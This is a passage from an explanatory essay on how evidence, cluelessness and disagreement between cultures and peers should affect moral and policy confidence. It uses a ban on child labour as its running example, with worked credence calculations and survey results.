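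Even then, the guarantee covers only expected value. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him, and going out is worth 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so he plans to stay in. Then he correctly learns that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so he goes out, but it is windy and he gets 6 instead of the 8 he would have got without the information.

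Some of the conditions often fail in politics. If a study of the payments takes two years, children may miss school for that long, and if that loss is greater than 0.08, the minister should decide without the study. Getting the information involves no such loss in one of Pettigrew's examples, contrary to the traditional view, described by Wheeler, that all apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden loss of this kind. A man has a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask, he will tell you "rose or teal" when it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. Either answer is true, but if you take it at face value, your credence in teal rises from a third to a half, and you may accept a bet on teal that you were right to refuse before.

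The mistake is to ignore how the man chooses his answers, since he says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. A reader of social policy can make the same mistake. If editors prefer stories about well-meant laws that backfired, she could read ten true stories and lose confidence in reform because nobody wrote about the laws that worked. She could have predicted that loss, and she should correct for it.

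### What a predictable loss of confidence can mean

If the reader's credence regularly falls from 0.8 to about 0.6 after she studies a policy, the simplest explanation is that she starts out overconfident. She should then start the next case at about 0.6, unless she has reason to think that case is different.

But expecting to change one's mind isn't always a reason to change it now. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. This seems right only when she expects to respond rationally to evidence. If she knows that a month among cynical colleagues will weaken her conviction that bribery is wrong, that gives her a reason to avoid them, but not to doubt her conviction now.

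**New possibilities.** The calculations so far assume that she has thought of everything that might happen. Suppose instead that she has considered only two effects of a ban on child labour: fewer children work (credence 0.8) or nothing changes (0.2). Then she reads Basu's argument that a weakly enforced ban can send more children to work. This possibility had never occurred to her, so she had given it no probability, not even zero. She therefore can't use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is now.

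In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism. The new possibility takes its share from all the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If she gives Basu's effect a credence of 0.3, the other two have to share 0.7:

- the ban reduces child labour: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- the ban changes nothing: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

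The first is still four times as likely as the second, but she is much less confident that the ban will work. The rule is not always appropriate, because a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. For example, Basu's argument depends on employers responding to fines. If it convinces her that they do, she should lower the probability of "changes nothing" more than proportionally.

A new possibility can also make a policy look better. If she had learned instead that a well-enforced ban might raise adult wages, her credence that the ban was good could have gone up. Someone who often comes across possibilities she hadn't considered can reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of". If she had reserved 0.3 from the start, her credence that the ban would reduce child labour would already have been 0.56. However, it is hard to know how much to reserve, or whether the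 new possibility will make the policy look better or worse.

**Credences that widen.** Many philosophers think a person with poor evidence should have an imprecise credence, represented by a set of probabilities. Suppose her credence that a ban harmed a certain town ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows whether it did tosses a fair coin and hides the result from her, so her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. The friend then truthfully tells her whether the coin matches what happened in the town, where a match means either "heads and harm" or "tails and no harm".

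If they match, heads is as probable as harm, and if they don't, heads is as probable as no harm. Either way, her credence in heads now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this widening dilation. She knows before her friend speaks that she will lose her precise credence in heads. Yet each probability in her set still obeys the averaging rule. For example, if she used only the probability of 0.9 for harm, her credence in heads would be equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 0.5.

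Roger White used a coin puzzle like this in 2010 to argue against imprecise credences, since it seems odd that a remark like the friend's should make anyone less sure of a fair coin's odds. James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, replied that the remark links the coin to a question on which she has very little evidence, so her new uncertainty about the coin is appropriate. Something similar can happen with social statistics. She may think she can judge from a precise school enrolment figure whether children are learning, then find out that learning depends on whether the teachers turn up, about which she knows almost nothing.

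Dilation can also make free information unwelcome. Pettigrew discusses a rule under which people judge each option by its lowest expected value across their set of probabilities. Before the friend speaks, someone who follows this rule would accept a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 0.8 on tails, because its expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. Afterwards, she would refuse it, because its lowest expected value is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.62. She can foresee this, so she would pay a small sum for her friend to keep quiet. That is a problem for the rule, though people who dislike betting on unknown odds may not find her behaviour unreasonable.

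**Evidence about oneself.** In 2010 David Christensen described a doctor who has just chosen a treatment when a nurse tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. The news has nothing to do with the patient, but the doctor should probably be less sure of his decision, because he knows that tired people reason badly. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. The reader would have some if she found in her old notes that only thirty of the fifty policies she had given a 0.8 chance of working had worked. Her credence that the next such policy will work should then fall to about 0.6. If forty-eight had worked, it should rise, so she can't expect checking her reliability to lower her confidence unless she already suspects that she is overconfident.

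Evidence of unreliability doesn't always push people towards fifty-fifty. If someone's judgement about a policy turned out to be worthless and only one in ten such policies worked, her credence that it would work should fall to about 0.1. Philosophers also disagree about what a tired doctor should do if his reasoning was faultless. Some think the symptoms still support his diagnosis just as strongly, so he would be wrong to give it up. But he can't easily tell whether he reasoned well, which is a good reason to ask a colleague before treating the patient. If the colleague disagrees, the doctor has further evidence that he may have made a mistake.

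### When nobody can weigh the consequences

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have no idea whether most of their actions do more good than harm, because most of the effects lie in the distant future. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates the problem with the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

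Greaves (2016) explains in *Cluelessness* why the effects of ordinary actions probably don't fade away. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay her, yourself and everyone you both meet by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds can change which child they conceive. That child's whole life, and the lives of all its descendants, are then partly effects of your helping. Good and bad effects don't tend to cancel out exactly, either. If the effects are independent and each is equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number.

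Greaves nevertheless thinks that this kind of ignorance, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves gives the two equal probabilities, so they cancel out when expected values are compared, and helping is better because the old lady crosses safely. This relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credences to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. A well-known flaw in the principle is that the probabilities seem to depend on how the possibilities are divided. If you know nothing about a book's colour, "red" gets a probability of one half when the alternative is "not red", but a much smaller one when the alternatives are blue, green, yellow and so on. Greaves replies that some restricted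 version must be right, since doctors and scientists constantly reason in this way. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect both large indirect benefits and large indirect harms from an action, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are far from symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply. Greaves notes that governments face the same difficulty when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes for schools and hospitals.

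On this account, learning can turn harmless ignorance into troubling ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the indirect effects of a ban on child labour can treat the unknown benefits and harms as balanced. If she then reads that education lowers birth rates and that factory exports pay for roads and clinics, she has specific reasons to expect both benefits and harms, and can no longer treat them as balanced.

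*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers to show how this can outweigh an easy comparison. In its example, taken from Mogensen, a donor chooses between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which pays for treats for very sick children. The nets are worth 10 to a child and a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if he pays for nets.

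| Donation | Probability that resources run out | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | 0.3 | 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 | 6 |
| Nets, lowest probability | 0.3 | 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 | 15 |
| Nets, highest probability | 0.8 | 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 | −60 |

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to the donor's choice. The rule permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value on every probability in the donor's set, so here it permits either donation. Mogensen claims only that the rule is plausible enough to cast doubt on the usual view that someone who wants to do the most good should pay for the nets.

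One reply is that the donor should settle on a best estimate. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, interprets cluelessness as having a fragile credence, one that could easily change a lot. A fragile credence can still be usable, because a coherent person can't expect it to rise or fall on average. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a recent online essay, contains a different objection to maximality. There is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities, yet whether the rule permits an option can depend on whether one extreme probability falls just inside the set. In the donation case, the nets are better than the wish at every probability below 0.36, so the answer depends entirely on how high the range goes.

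Kollin and colleagues accept imprecise credences but propose to set aside, or "bracket", the people for whom the donor can't tell which option is better. If the donor leaves out future generations, the nets are better by 10 to 1. This agrees with common sense, but bracketing can rank three options in a circle, with each better than the next. A person who ranks options this way might make a series of choices that together give up something valuable for nothing, so Kollin and colleagues have to add rules for choices made over time.

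The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, that the effects of everyone following a rule for years can be easier to predict than the effects of one act. This reply may suit laws better than single donations. Nobody knows what one child's extra year of school will lead to in 2200, but there is some evidence about what happens to countries that educate their children.

The problem is even harder when there are possible outcomes that no one has thought of. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason in such cases in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). A Stone Age farmer who wondered how his choices would affect the twenty-first century couldn't have thought of most of the relevant questions. Steele and Stefánsson think that people can still follow norms suited to what they are aware of, much as Jill can choose a drug based on the evidence she has.

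DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that people understand the total consequences of their actions so coarsely that impartial concern for everyone never justifies preferring one action to another. As he reports, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill replied in 2025 that being unaware of some outcomes is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, because people can still weigh the possibilities against each other. DiGiovanni answers that people can weigh possibilities only if they can say what those possibilities are. He also rejects the idea that unknown benefits and harms cancel out, since discovering one new effect should change what a person expects of those still unknown.

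His conclusion still allows compassion and rules against dishonesty to guide people who can't predict the far future. Most judgements about society don't require such predictions. The Indian evidence on child labour bears on whether the 1986 ban helped poor families at the time, which doesn't depend on what happens over the next thousand years. Cluelessness is a good reason to be unsure whether a policy is best for the whole world and for all time, but a much weaker reason to doubt that firing a hungry child without notice was bad for her. Greaves observes that most people accept some arbitrariness in everyday decisions without much distress, and she is unsure how deep the problem goes.

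### Does the same hold for moral principles?

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) applies the ordinary rules of probability to credences in moral theories. If that is right, conservation of expected evidence applies to those credences too. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.8 that it is wrong to make a child work full-time even when the family is hungry, and she is about to read an essay by a philosopher who disagrees. If she expects that reasoning well about the essay will leave her at 0.6 on average, she should already be at 0.6.

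The standard theory is harder to apply to a moral argument than to a survey. Many philosophers think that basic moral principles, if true, are true in every possible situation, so no observation could show the reader which kind of world she lives in. The theory also assumes that a coherent person is already certain of everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she would learn nothing from a valid argument, although real people do. The reader can get round this by treating her own reaction as the finding. She might think she has a 0.3 chance of being unable to answer the essay if her principle is true, and a 0.8 chance if it is false. She can then do the same calculation as for the study, though these probabilities are much harder to estimate than a survey's error rate.

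Good's theorem is harder to apply to moral questions, because it needs numbers for the value of each outcome. As MacAskill explains, some moral theories only rank options, without specifying how much better one is than another. Someone who is unsure whether breaking a moral rule is slightly worse than leaving a family hungry, or a thousand times worse, can't calculate what another month of moral philosophy would be worth to her. If she can make such comparisons, the argument for reading the study also applies to studying ethics before a big decision.

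Growing awareness affects beliefs about principles at least as much as beliefs about facts. A person who has only asked whether a policy makes people happier may never have considered whether it respects their rights. When she does, she has to lower her credence in her old view.

Evidence about her own reliability matters too, but it is much harder to get for moral judgements than for forecasts. The reader could compare her old forecasts with what happened, and find that thirty of her fifty policies had worked. To check fifty old moral verdicts, she would have to use the same moral judgement she was trying to test. Her main independent check is what other people think.

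## Does disagreement between cultures and between informed people call for less confidence?

Moral disagreement is common. Some societies have accepted killing infants and others killing the old, both standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*. Philosophers who specialise in ethics also disagree about what makes an action right. Whether such disagreement should make a person less sure of her moral judgements depends on how much of it is really about morality and how likely her opponents are to be right.

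### Are people in different cultures judging the same acts?

The psychologists Karl Duncker, in 1939, and Solomon Asch, in 1952, argued that people easily overestimate how far societies disagree about morality. People judge an act as they understand it, not just the physical behaviour, and their understanding depends on their circumstances and their beliefs about the world. Asch described a society in which children kill their parents before old age makes them frail. The people there believe that the dead live on in the bodily condition they died in, so a loving son wouldn't want his father to enter the next world as an invalid. The killing looks like contempt for the old to an outsider, but one who thinks that children should look after their parents may disagree with the son only about the afterlife.

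Different circumstances can lead people to judge the same practice differently, even if everyone has the facts right. Duncker's example was lending money at interest. A lender who charges interest profits from misfortune if most borrowers are poor people who need food, but if most are merchants, he is asking for a share of what they earn with his money. A medieval preacher who condemned interest and a modern banker who charges it could both believe that it is wrong to exploit people in need.

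A disagreement about principle therefore requires two groups who understand an act in the same way and still judge it differently. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), the philosopher Richard Brandt described a case that he thought was probably such a disagreement. Hopi children in Arizona caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none.

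Michele Moody-Adams is sceptical of such findings. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) she argues that observers can hardly ever be sure they have ruled out every relevant difference in how people understand an act. She also doubts that whole cultures can be said to disagree, because cultures have no sharp borders and their members argue with each other. An ethnographer who reports what "the Hopi" think may be passing on the opinions of the few people who talked to him. Two factory managers in Bangladesh, Sohel and Farooq, had different reasons for employing children. Sohel let desperate children work because he pitied them, and Farooq hired children because they were obedient. Neither man's view can be singled out as the Bangladeshi view of child labour.

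Moody-Adams's first argument applies to agreement too. If the acts might mean different things in two societies, so that nobody can show the societies disagree about cruelty, then nobody can show that they agree about loyalty either. Her second argument removes less disagreement than it seems to, because someone who stops saying "the Hopi disagree with me" can still say "many Hopi adults disagree with me, and so do some of my neighbours."

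### What do comparative studies find?

In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested whether some values occur everywhere. They think morality is a collection of ways to cooperate, so they expected people in every society to approve of seven kinds of behaviour. They searched archived ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's main regions and limit the number of societies with shared origins. They found 3,460 relevant paragraphs and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

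Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people think it good (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
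| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The low numbers don't mean that the other societies rejected these values. The researchers found more of the seven values in societies that ethnographers had written more about. They also counted a division of resources only if it settled or prevented a dispute, which excluded much ordinary sharing.

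The study is strong evidence against the idea that moralities have nothing in common. It is much weaker evidence about the disagreements that people worry about, because the researchers recorded whether a society held a value but not how much weight the society gave it. They had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. Two societies could therefore approve of all seven behaviours and still disagree about nepotism, since an official who gives his cousin a job is helping his family and one who refuses is helping his group.

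The categories can also hide disagreements. The researchers mention that societies varied in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own each other. A society that keeps slaves and one that has abolished slavery can both count as respecting property. The coding required judgement too. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, at first agreed only moderately with the two researchers, and hardly at all about dividing resources, though the three later settled their differences. The researchers also looked only for behaviour that the theory predicted. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people also have strong moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, subjects on which societies may differ more.

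Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using software to analyze the ethnographies. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. Software can process far more text than human coders, but the results still depend on what the ethnographers chose to write down.

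Experiments avoid that problem. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone took another person's bag, hit somebody, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate and others as an accident. Others left out whether it was deliberate, but gave the person a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Listeners rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

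When someone acted intentionally or had a motive, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale were, on average, five times as high. They were twenty times as high for theft but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo, and that smaller increase could have been chance. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. The researchers found no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the island of Yasawa in Fiji. With only about thirty people per society, they could have missed a small one, but people in both places clearly gave intentions less weight than people in Los Angeles.

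Duncker and Asch would look for another explanation before concluding that this is a disagreement about principle. Barrett and colleagues point out that anthropologists have described Pacific societies with norms against speculating about other people's reasons. Someone who thinks it is improper to guess at a man's motives may leave them out of her judgement, even if she believes they matter.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found something similar in Madagascar. Malagasy people seem to ignore intention when they respond to incest. They expect disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related, they believe the punishment can fall on innocent people, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But they clearly understand that intention matters to blame, even in cases of incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that the Malagasy are thinking both about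 how much the couple are to blame and about what incest would mean for society as a whole. An observer who noticed only the concern for society could easily think that they had no interest in blame.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, a follow-up to the work of Barrett and colleagues, points out that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some situations. A parking fine, for example, is the same whether the driver forgot the time or didn't care. Societies may therefore differ mainly in which situations they ignore intentions. That would still be a moral difference, but a smaller one than if one society had a concept of blame that another lacked.

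We have to explain agreement as well as disagreement. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports experiments in which people condemned a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. If people tend to follow their leaders' verdicts, a thousand villagers' acceptance of a practice may be little better evidence for it than the chief's alone.

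### Where philosophers agree and disagree

Disagreements between philosophers are harder to attribute to ignorance, since they have usually read each other's arguments. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers from around the world who publish in English completed the PhilPapers Survey on their philosophical views. The table uses PhilPeople's *Survey Results* to show the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some gave other answers.

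| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| General theory of ethics | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Abortion in the first three months | permissible 82%, impermissible 13% |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75%, permissible 18% |
| Eating animals and animal products | both permissible 48%, only animal products 26%, neither 18% |
| Diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one | divert it 63%, don't 13% |
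| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five people | don't push 56%, push 22% |

Consequentialists think the rightness of an act depends on its results. Deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what a good person would be like. Whichever theory is right, more than six in ten of these philosophers didn't endorse it, so someone with no special insight into the question has good reason not to be confident in any of the three theories.

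The philosophers surveyed agree much more about some particular verdicts than about moral theories. The 82% who consider early abortion permissible must include people with very different theories, or with none, since no theory attracted more than 37%. But the respondents were deeply divided about eating animals, a question that most people face every day. Agreement among philosophers also doesn't prove that they are right, and the organisers don't claim that philosophers' opinions tend towards the truth. Only 23% of those invited completed the survey, and many of them may share a political outlook that influenced their answers.

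### What should you do when an equal disagrees?

Suppose you and a friend split a restaurant bill. You have done this many times, and when you disagreed, each of you was right equally often. Tonight you calculate that each of you owes $43, and your friend calculates $49. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, uses this case to introduce the conciliatory view that you should become less confident when an epistemic peer, someone as likely as you to be right, disagrees with you. Almost everyone agrees that you should become less confident about the bill, but they disagree about whether the same is true of harder questions.

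The reader of reports can work out how much a colleague's opinion should affect her. Suppose she has been right about 80% of the policies she has judged good or bad, and so has he. They assess a new policy separately and disagree, so exactly one of them is right. The probability that she is right and he is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability that he is right and she is wrong is also 0.16. Her credence that she is right should therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If the colleague's record were better or worse, the result would be different:

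| His record | Her credence if he disagrees | Her credence if he agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% right | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 80% right | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 90% right | 0.31 | 0.97 |

Someone about to ask another person's opinion can't expect the answer to make her less sure on average, just as she can't expect that of a study she is about to read. Disagreement should lower her confidence only if she hasn't already allowed for it. If she has known for years that thoughtful people are divided over capital punishment, meeting one more person who disagrees with her about it gives her little new information.

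The calculation assumes the two make mistakes independently. Colleagues who learned everything from the same professor will often be wrong on the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga defended the conciliatory view with an argument about horse races. Suppose that whenever an equally good judge of races disagreed with you about which horse had won, you could reasonably stay 70% sure that you were right. After a hundred such disagreements, without learning any of the results, you could conclude that you had been right about seventy times and were the better judge. But disagreeing with someone can't show that you are a better judge than they are.

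An obvious objection to the conciliatory view is that people would have to give up nearly all their moral and political convictions, because equally clever and well-informed people reject them. Elga replied that in moral disputes people rarely count their opponents as peers, meaning people as likely to be right as they are. He imagined two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion, as the conciliatory view requires, and still remember that she and Beth disagree about whether people have souls and when it is permissible to let a very sick infant die. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this, so even if she admires Beth's intelligence, she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

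A critic might say that Ann should also set aside these related questions. Elga answered that Ann would then be setting aside so much of her moral outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she would consider Beth.

Elga is probably right about how people see their opponents, but his answer lets them dismiss those opponents too easily. Beth can dismiss Ann in the same way, and each then learns mostly from people who already share her views. Elga did insist that they should still listen to each other's arguments, and that they should give considerable weight to someone who disagrees about only a few related questions. Sarah McGrath argues instead that people should regard each other as peers on controversial moral questions. If she is right, and the conciliatory view is too, we should seriously doubt many firm convictions, such as that women should have the same rights as men.

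### Can it be right to stand firm?

Other philosophers think people may keep their views despite disagreement. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, holds that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's disagreement alone does not tend to undermine her view. In Kelly's view, whether she should keep it depends on whether she has judged the evidence correctly, and if she has, her opponent should change his mind.

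Kieran Setiya defended a similar position about morality in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012). He imagines you meeting a stranger who agrees with you about everything except ethics and thinks, for example, that everyone should be utterly selfish. If the stranger counts as your peer, the conciliatory view seems to require you to become agnostic about whether people should be utterly selfish, which Setiya finds absurd. According to Kurth's (2013) review of the book, Setiya thinks that the evidence for a moral claim consists of ordinary facts. If beating a child is wrong because of the pain it causes, then the pain is also evidence that it is wrong. Someone who knows about the pain and sees nothing wrong has not followed the evidence. The two sides are therefore not equally justified, even if each has consistent beliefs.

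Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* repeats the usual complaint that views like Setiya's permit dogmatism. A slave owner in 1850 could have told an abolitionist that she had failed to follow the evidence. Setiya can answer that the slave owner would have been mistaken, and he may well be right about which side is justified. But that answer would not have helped the slave owner discover his mistake, and anyone today who wonders whether she is making one needs some other way to find out. Kurth also thinks that Setiya leaves too much unexplained about how people come to recognise moral truths.

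Slavery is also a difficult case for the conciliatory view, which might seem to oblige an abolitionist whose neighbours all owned slaves to give up her opinion, since many of them were educated and thoughtful. But her neighbours profited from slavery and seldom listened to the people they enslaved, which gave even someone undecided about slavery reason to distrust their judgement. If they had gained nothing from slavery and had listened carefully to slaves, their disagreement would have given her much stronger reason to doubt her opinion.

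In the 2020 survey, 70% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, someone who disagrees with the reader may have reasoned without error. But if the two contradict each other about a single moral fact, one of them still has a false belief, and the reader can't rule out that it is her. David Wong treats such reasonable disagreement as grounds for doubting that any one morality is uniquely right, which is a much larger claim than that the reader might be mistaken.

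Vavova accepts the conciliatory view and argues that it doesn't require people to give up their most basic moral beliefs. To judge fairly how likely an opponent is to be right, you have to set aside the disputed belief and your reasons for it, so you can't call him unreliable just because he disagrees with you. But the more you disagree about, the more you have to set aside, and the less you have left to show that he is as reliable as you are.

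She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. The first shares all your other moral views, so you have plenty of evidence that her moral judgement is generally good, and her disagreement should worry you. The second is on the opposite side politically and disagrees with you about many moral questions, so you have less reason to treat her as an equal. The third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about every moral question. Once you set all those questions aside, you have no evidence left that Clarisse is a good judge of them.

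Nathan King objects that this isn't enough. He thinks you aren't entitled to carry on as before if you have no idea whether Clarisse is as reliable as you are. You would need a positive reason to believe that you are more reliable. Vavova replies that this demand would undermine all your beliefs, not just moral ones. If you met someone who disagreed with you about everything, you would have no undisputed belief left with which to show that you were more reliable, so you would have to give up everything you believed. She therefore thinks that disagreement should lower your confidence only if you have good independent reason to consider the other person at least as likely to be right.

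This seems better than a rule that would leave us believing nothing, but it has an awkward consequence. A fanatic who rejects everyone else's morality has little independent reason to consider other people reliable, so their disagreement gives him little reason to reconsider. Vavova argues only that the conciliatory view doesn't give us a reason to worry about deep disagreement, and she allows that there could be some other reason.

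Her argument also bears on the comparative studies. Finding shared values across cultures reduces the amount of disagreement, but it can make the remaining disagreements more troubling, not less, as people often hope. If people in another society care for their relatives, keep their promises and admire courage, they are much more like the friend who shares your other views than like Clarisse. You then have some reason to trust their moral judgement, and should take it more seriously when they disagree with you about how much a son owes his parents.

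The number of people on each side also matters. Vavova points out that if 70 of your peers agree with you and 30 don't, you may still be fairly confident, whereas an even split should push you towards agnosticism. Elga thought that if 99 peers who had each considered a question independently all disagreed with you, you should accept that you were probably wrong. But if ten million people in a nation learned the same view at school, their opinions are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

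### Disagreement about ends and about what works

Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Vavova's example is two people who agree about what justifies punishment, but disagree about the death penalty because only one of them thinks it deters murder. They may both have to become less sure about the death penalty, but their disagreement gives them no reason to doubt their moral principles.

The reader was at first 49% sure that a ban on child labour was right, because she was 70% sure that it would reduce child labour and 70% sure that the reduction would be worth the families' lost income. Suppose she meets an economist whom she considers her equal, and who agrees with her except that he is only 30% sure that a ban would reduce child labour. If she moves halfway towards him, she becomes 50% sure that it would, and about 35% sure that the ban is right. If he had instead agreed about the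 effect on child labour but been 30% sure that the reduction was worth the lost income, moving halfway would also have left her about 35% sure that the ban is right.

The number is the same, but she has much better reason to move toward the economist's view in the case about facts. She can check how many of his earlier predictions came true, and a good study of a similar ban might show which of them is right. She has no such record for the trade-off between work and income, and another labour survey may leave them just as far apart. She therefore has weaker evidence that he is her equal on this question, and should usually move less.

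In practice, disagreements about values are hard to separate from disagreements about facts. Research teams who favoured immigration tended to find that it had better effects on support for social policies, even though every team had the same data. If everyone who thinks a ban is unjust also predicts that it will fail, their predictions may partly reflect their values, which is a reason not to count them as independent forecasts.

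Evidence can sometimes bear on disagreements about ends too. A mother who has gone hungry may think a ban isn't worth the lost income because she knows what a month without enough food does to a family. The reader, who may never have missed a meal, should take her opinion seriously, even without any reason to trust her view of how often inspectors will visit the factory.

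## What happens to people's moral confidence as they learn?

A predictable loss of confidence suggests that someone was overconfident to begin with, but whether people do lose confidence as they learn is a separate question. Psychologists and sociologists have studied people who go to university, travel abroad, try to explain how a policy works, or find out how others judge a case. These are very different ways of learning, and only some teach people much about how a society works.

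The researchers also measured different things. Some asked whether people believe in definite rights and wrongs, others asked how strongly people favour a policy, and a few asked how sure people are of a particular verdict. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. The reader of reports could be certain that there is a right answer about child labour but have no idea what it is. She could also be very sure that a policy deserves only mild support.

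### Students who lost their certainty and found it again

In the 1950s and 1960s the educational psychologist William Perry interviewed Harvard undergraduates at the end of each year. In *Forms of Intellectual and Ethical Development in the College Years* (1970) he described a path he thought students tended to follow. A typical new student believes that every question has a right answer and that his professors know it. When he finds the professors disagreeing, he decides that everyone is entitled to his own opinion where the experts don't know. Later he learns to judge opinions by the evidence and assumptions behind them, and comes to see nearly all knowledge this way, including his own moral views. Perry called this relativism. It leaves the student unsure how to live until he commits to particular values, while accepting that other thoughtful people have chosen differently.

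A relativist in Perry's sense judges opinions by how well people can support them. This person need not be a moral relativist in the philosophers' sense, because they may still think that one morality is true and that nobody has fully worked it out.

Lawrence Kohlberg and Richard Kramer reported a more dramatic change in 1969. Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning develops in six stages. Children start by avoiding punishment and pursuing their own interests, most people go on to care about others' approval and society's rules, and some arrive at general principles of justice. He and Kramer gave the same young men invented moral dilemmas at school and again at university, and scored their reasoning. About a fifth of the students seemed to go backwards. At school they had been among the most advanced, but two or three years into university they argued that morality was a matter of opinion and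 that people might as well do what suited them. By about age 25, they had all returned to reasoning at least as advanced as they had shown at school. Kohlberg later decided that they had never really gone backwards. In his view, they had noticed that their society's rules were only one possible set, but had not yet found principles that didn't depend on those rules.

Both accounts fit the common idea that learning about other ways of life unsettles people's morals for a while, but the evidence for them is thin. Perry interviewed only people at one elite university, mostly men, so he couldn't tell whether studying caused the change or whether people of that age go through it anyway. Kohlberg and Kramer's group was small, and a fifth of it was only a handful of students.

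### Did university make young Americans more relativist?

*College and the “Culture War”* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) used a much larger and more representative sample, from the National Study of Youth and Religion. That survey followed more than 3,000 American teenagers from 2002–03, when they were 13 to 17, until 2012–13, when they were 23 to 29. Three times from 2005 onwards, participants said how far they agreed that morals are relative and that there are "no definite rights and wrongs for everybody". They also said whether people should adjust their views of right and wrong as the world changes.

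The table shows how graduates' answers differed from those of people who never went to college. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Field and level of study | "No definite rights and wrongs" | Morals should adapt to change |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities, arts and social sciences, bachelor's degree | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| Humanities, arts and social sciences, graduate study | −0.24 | +0.23 |
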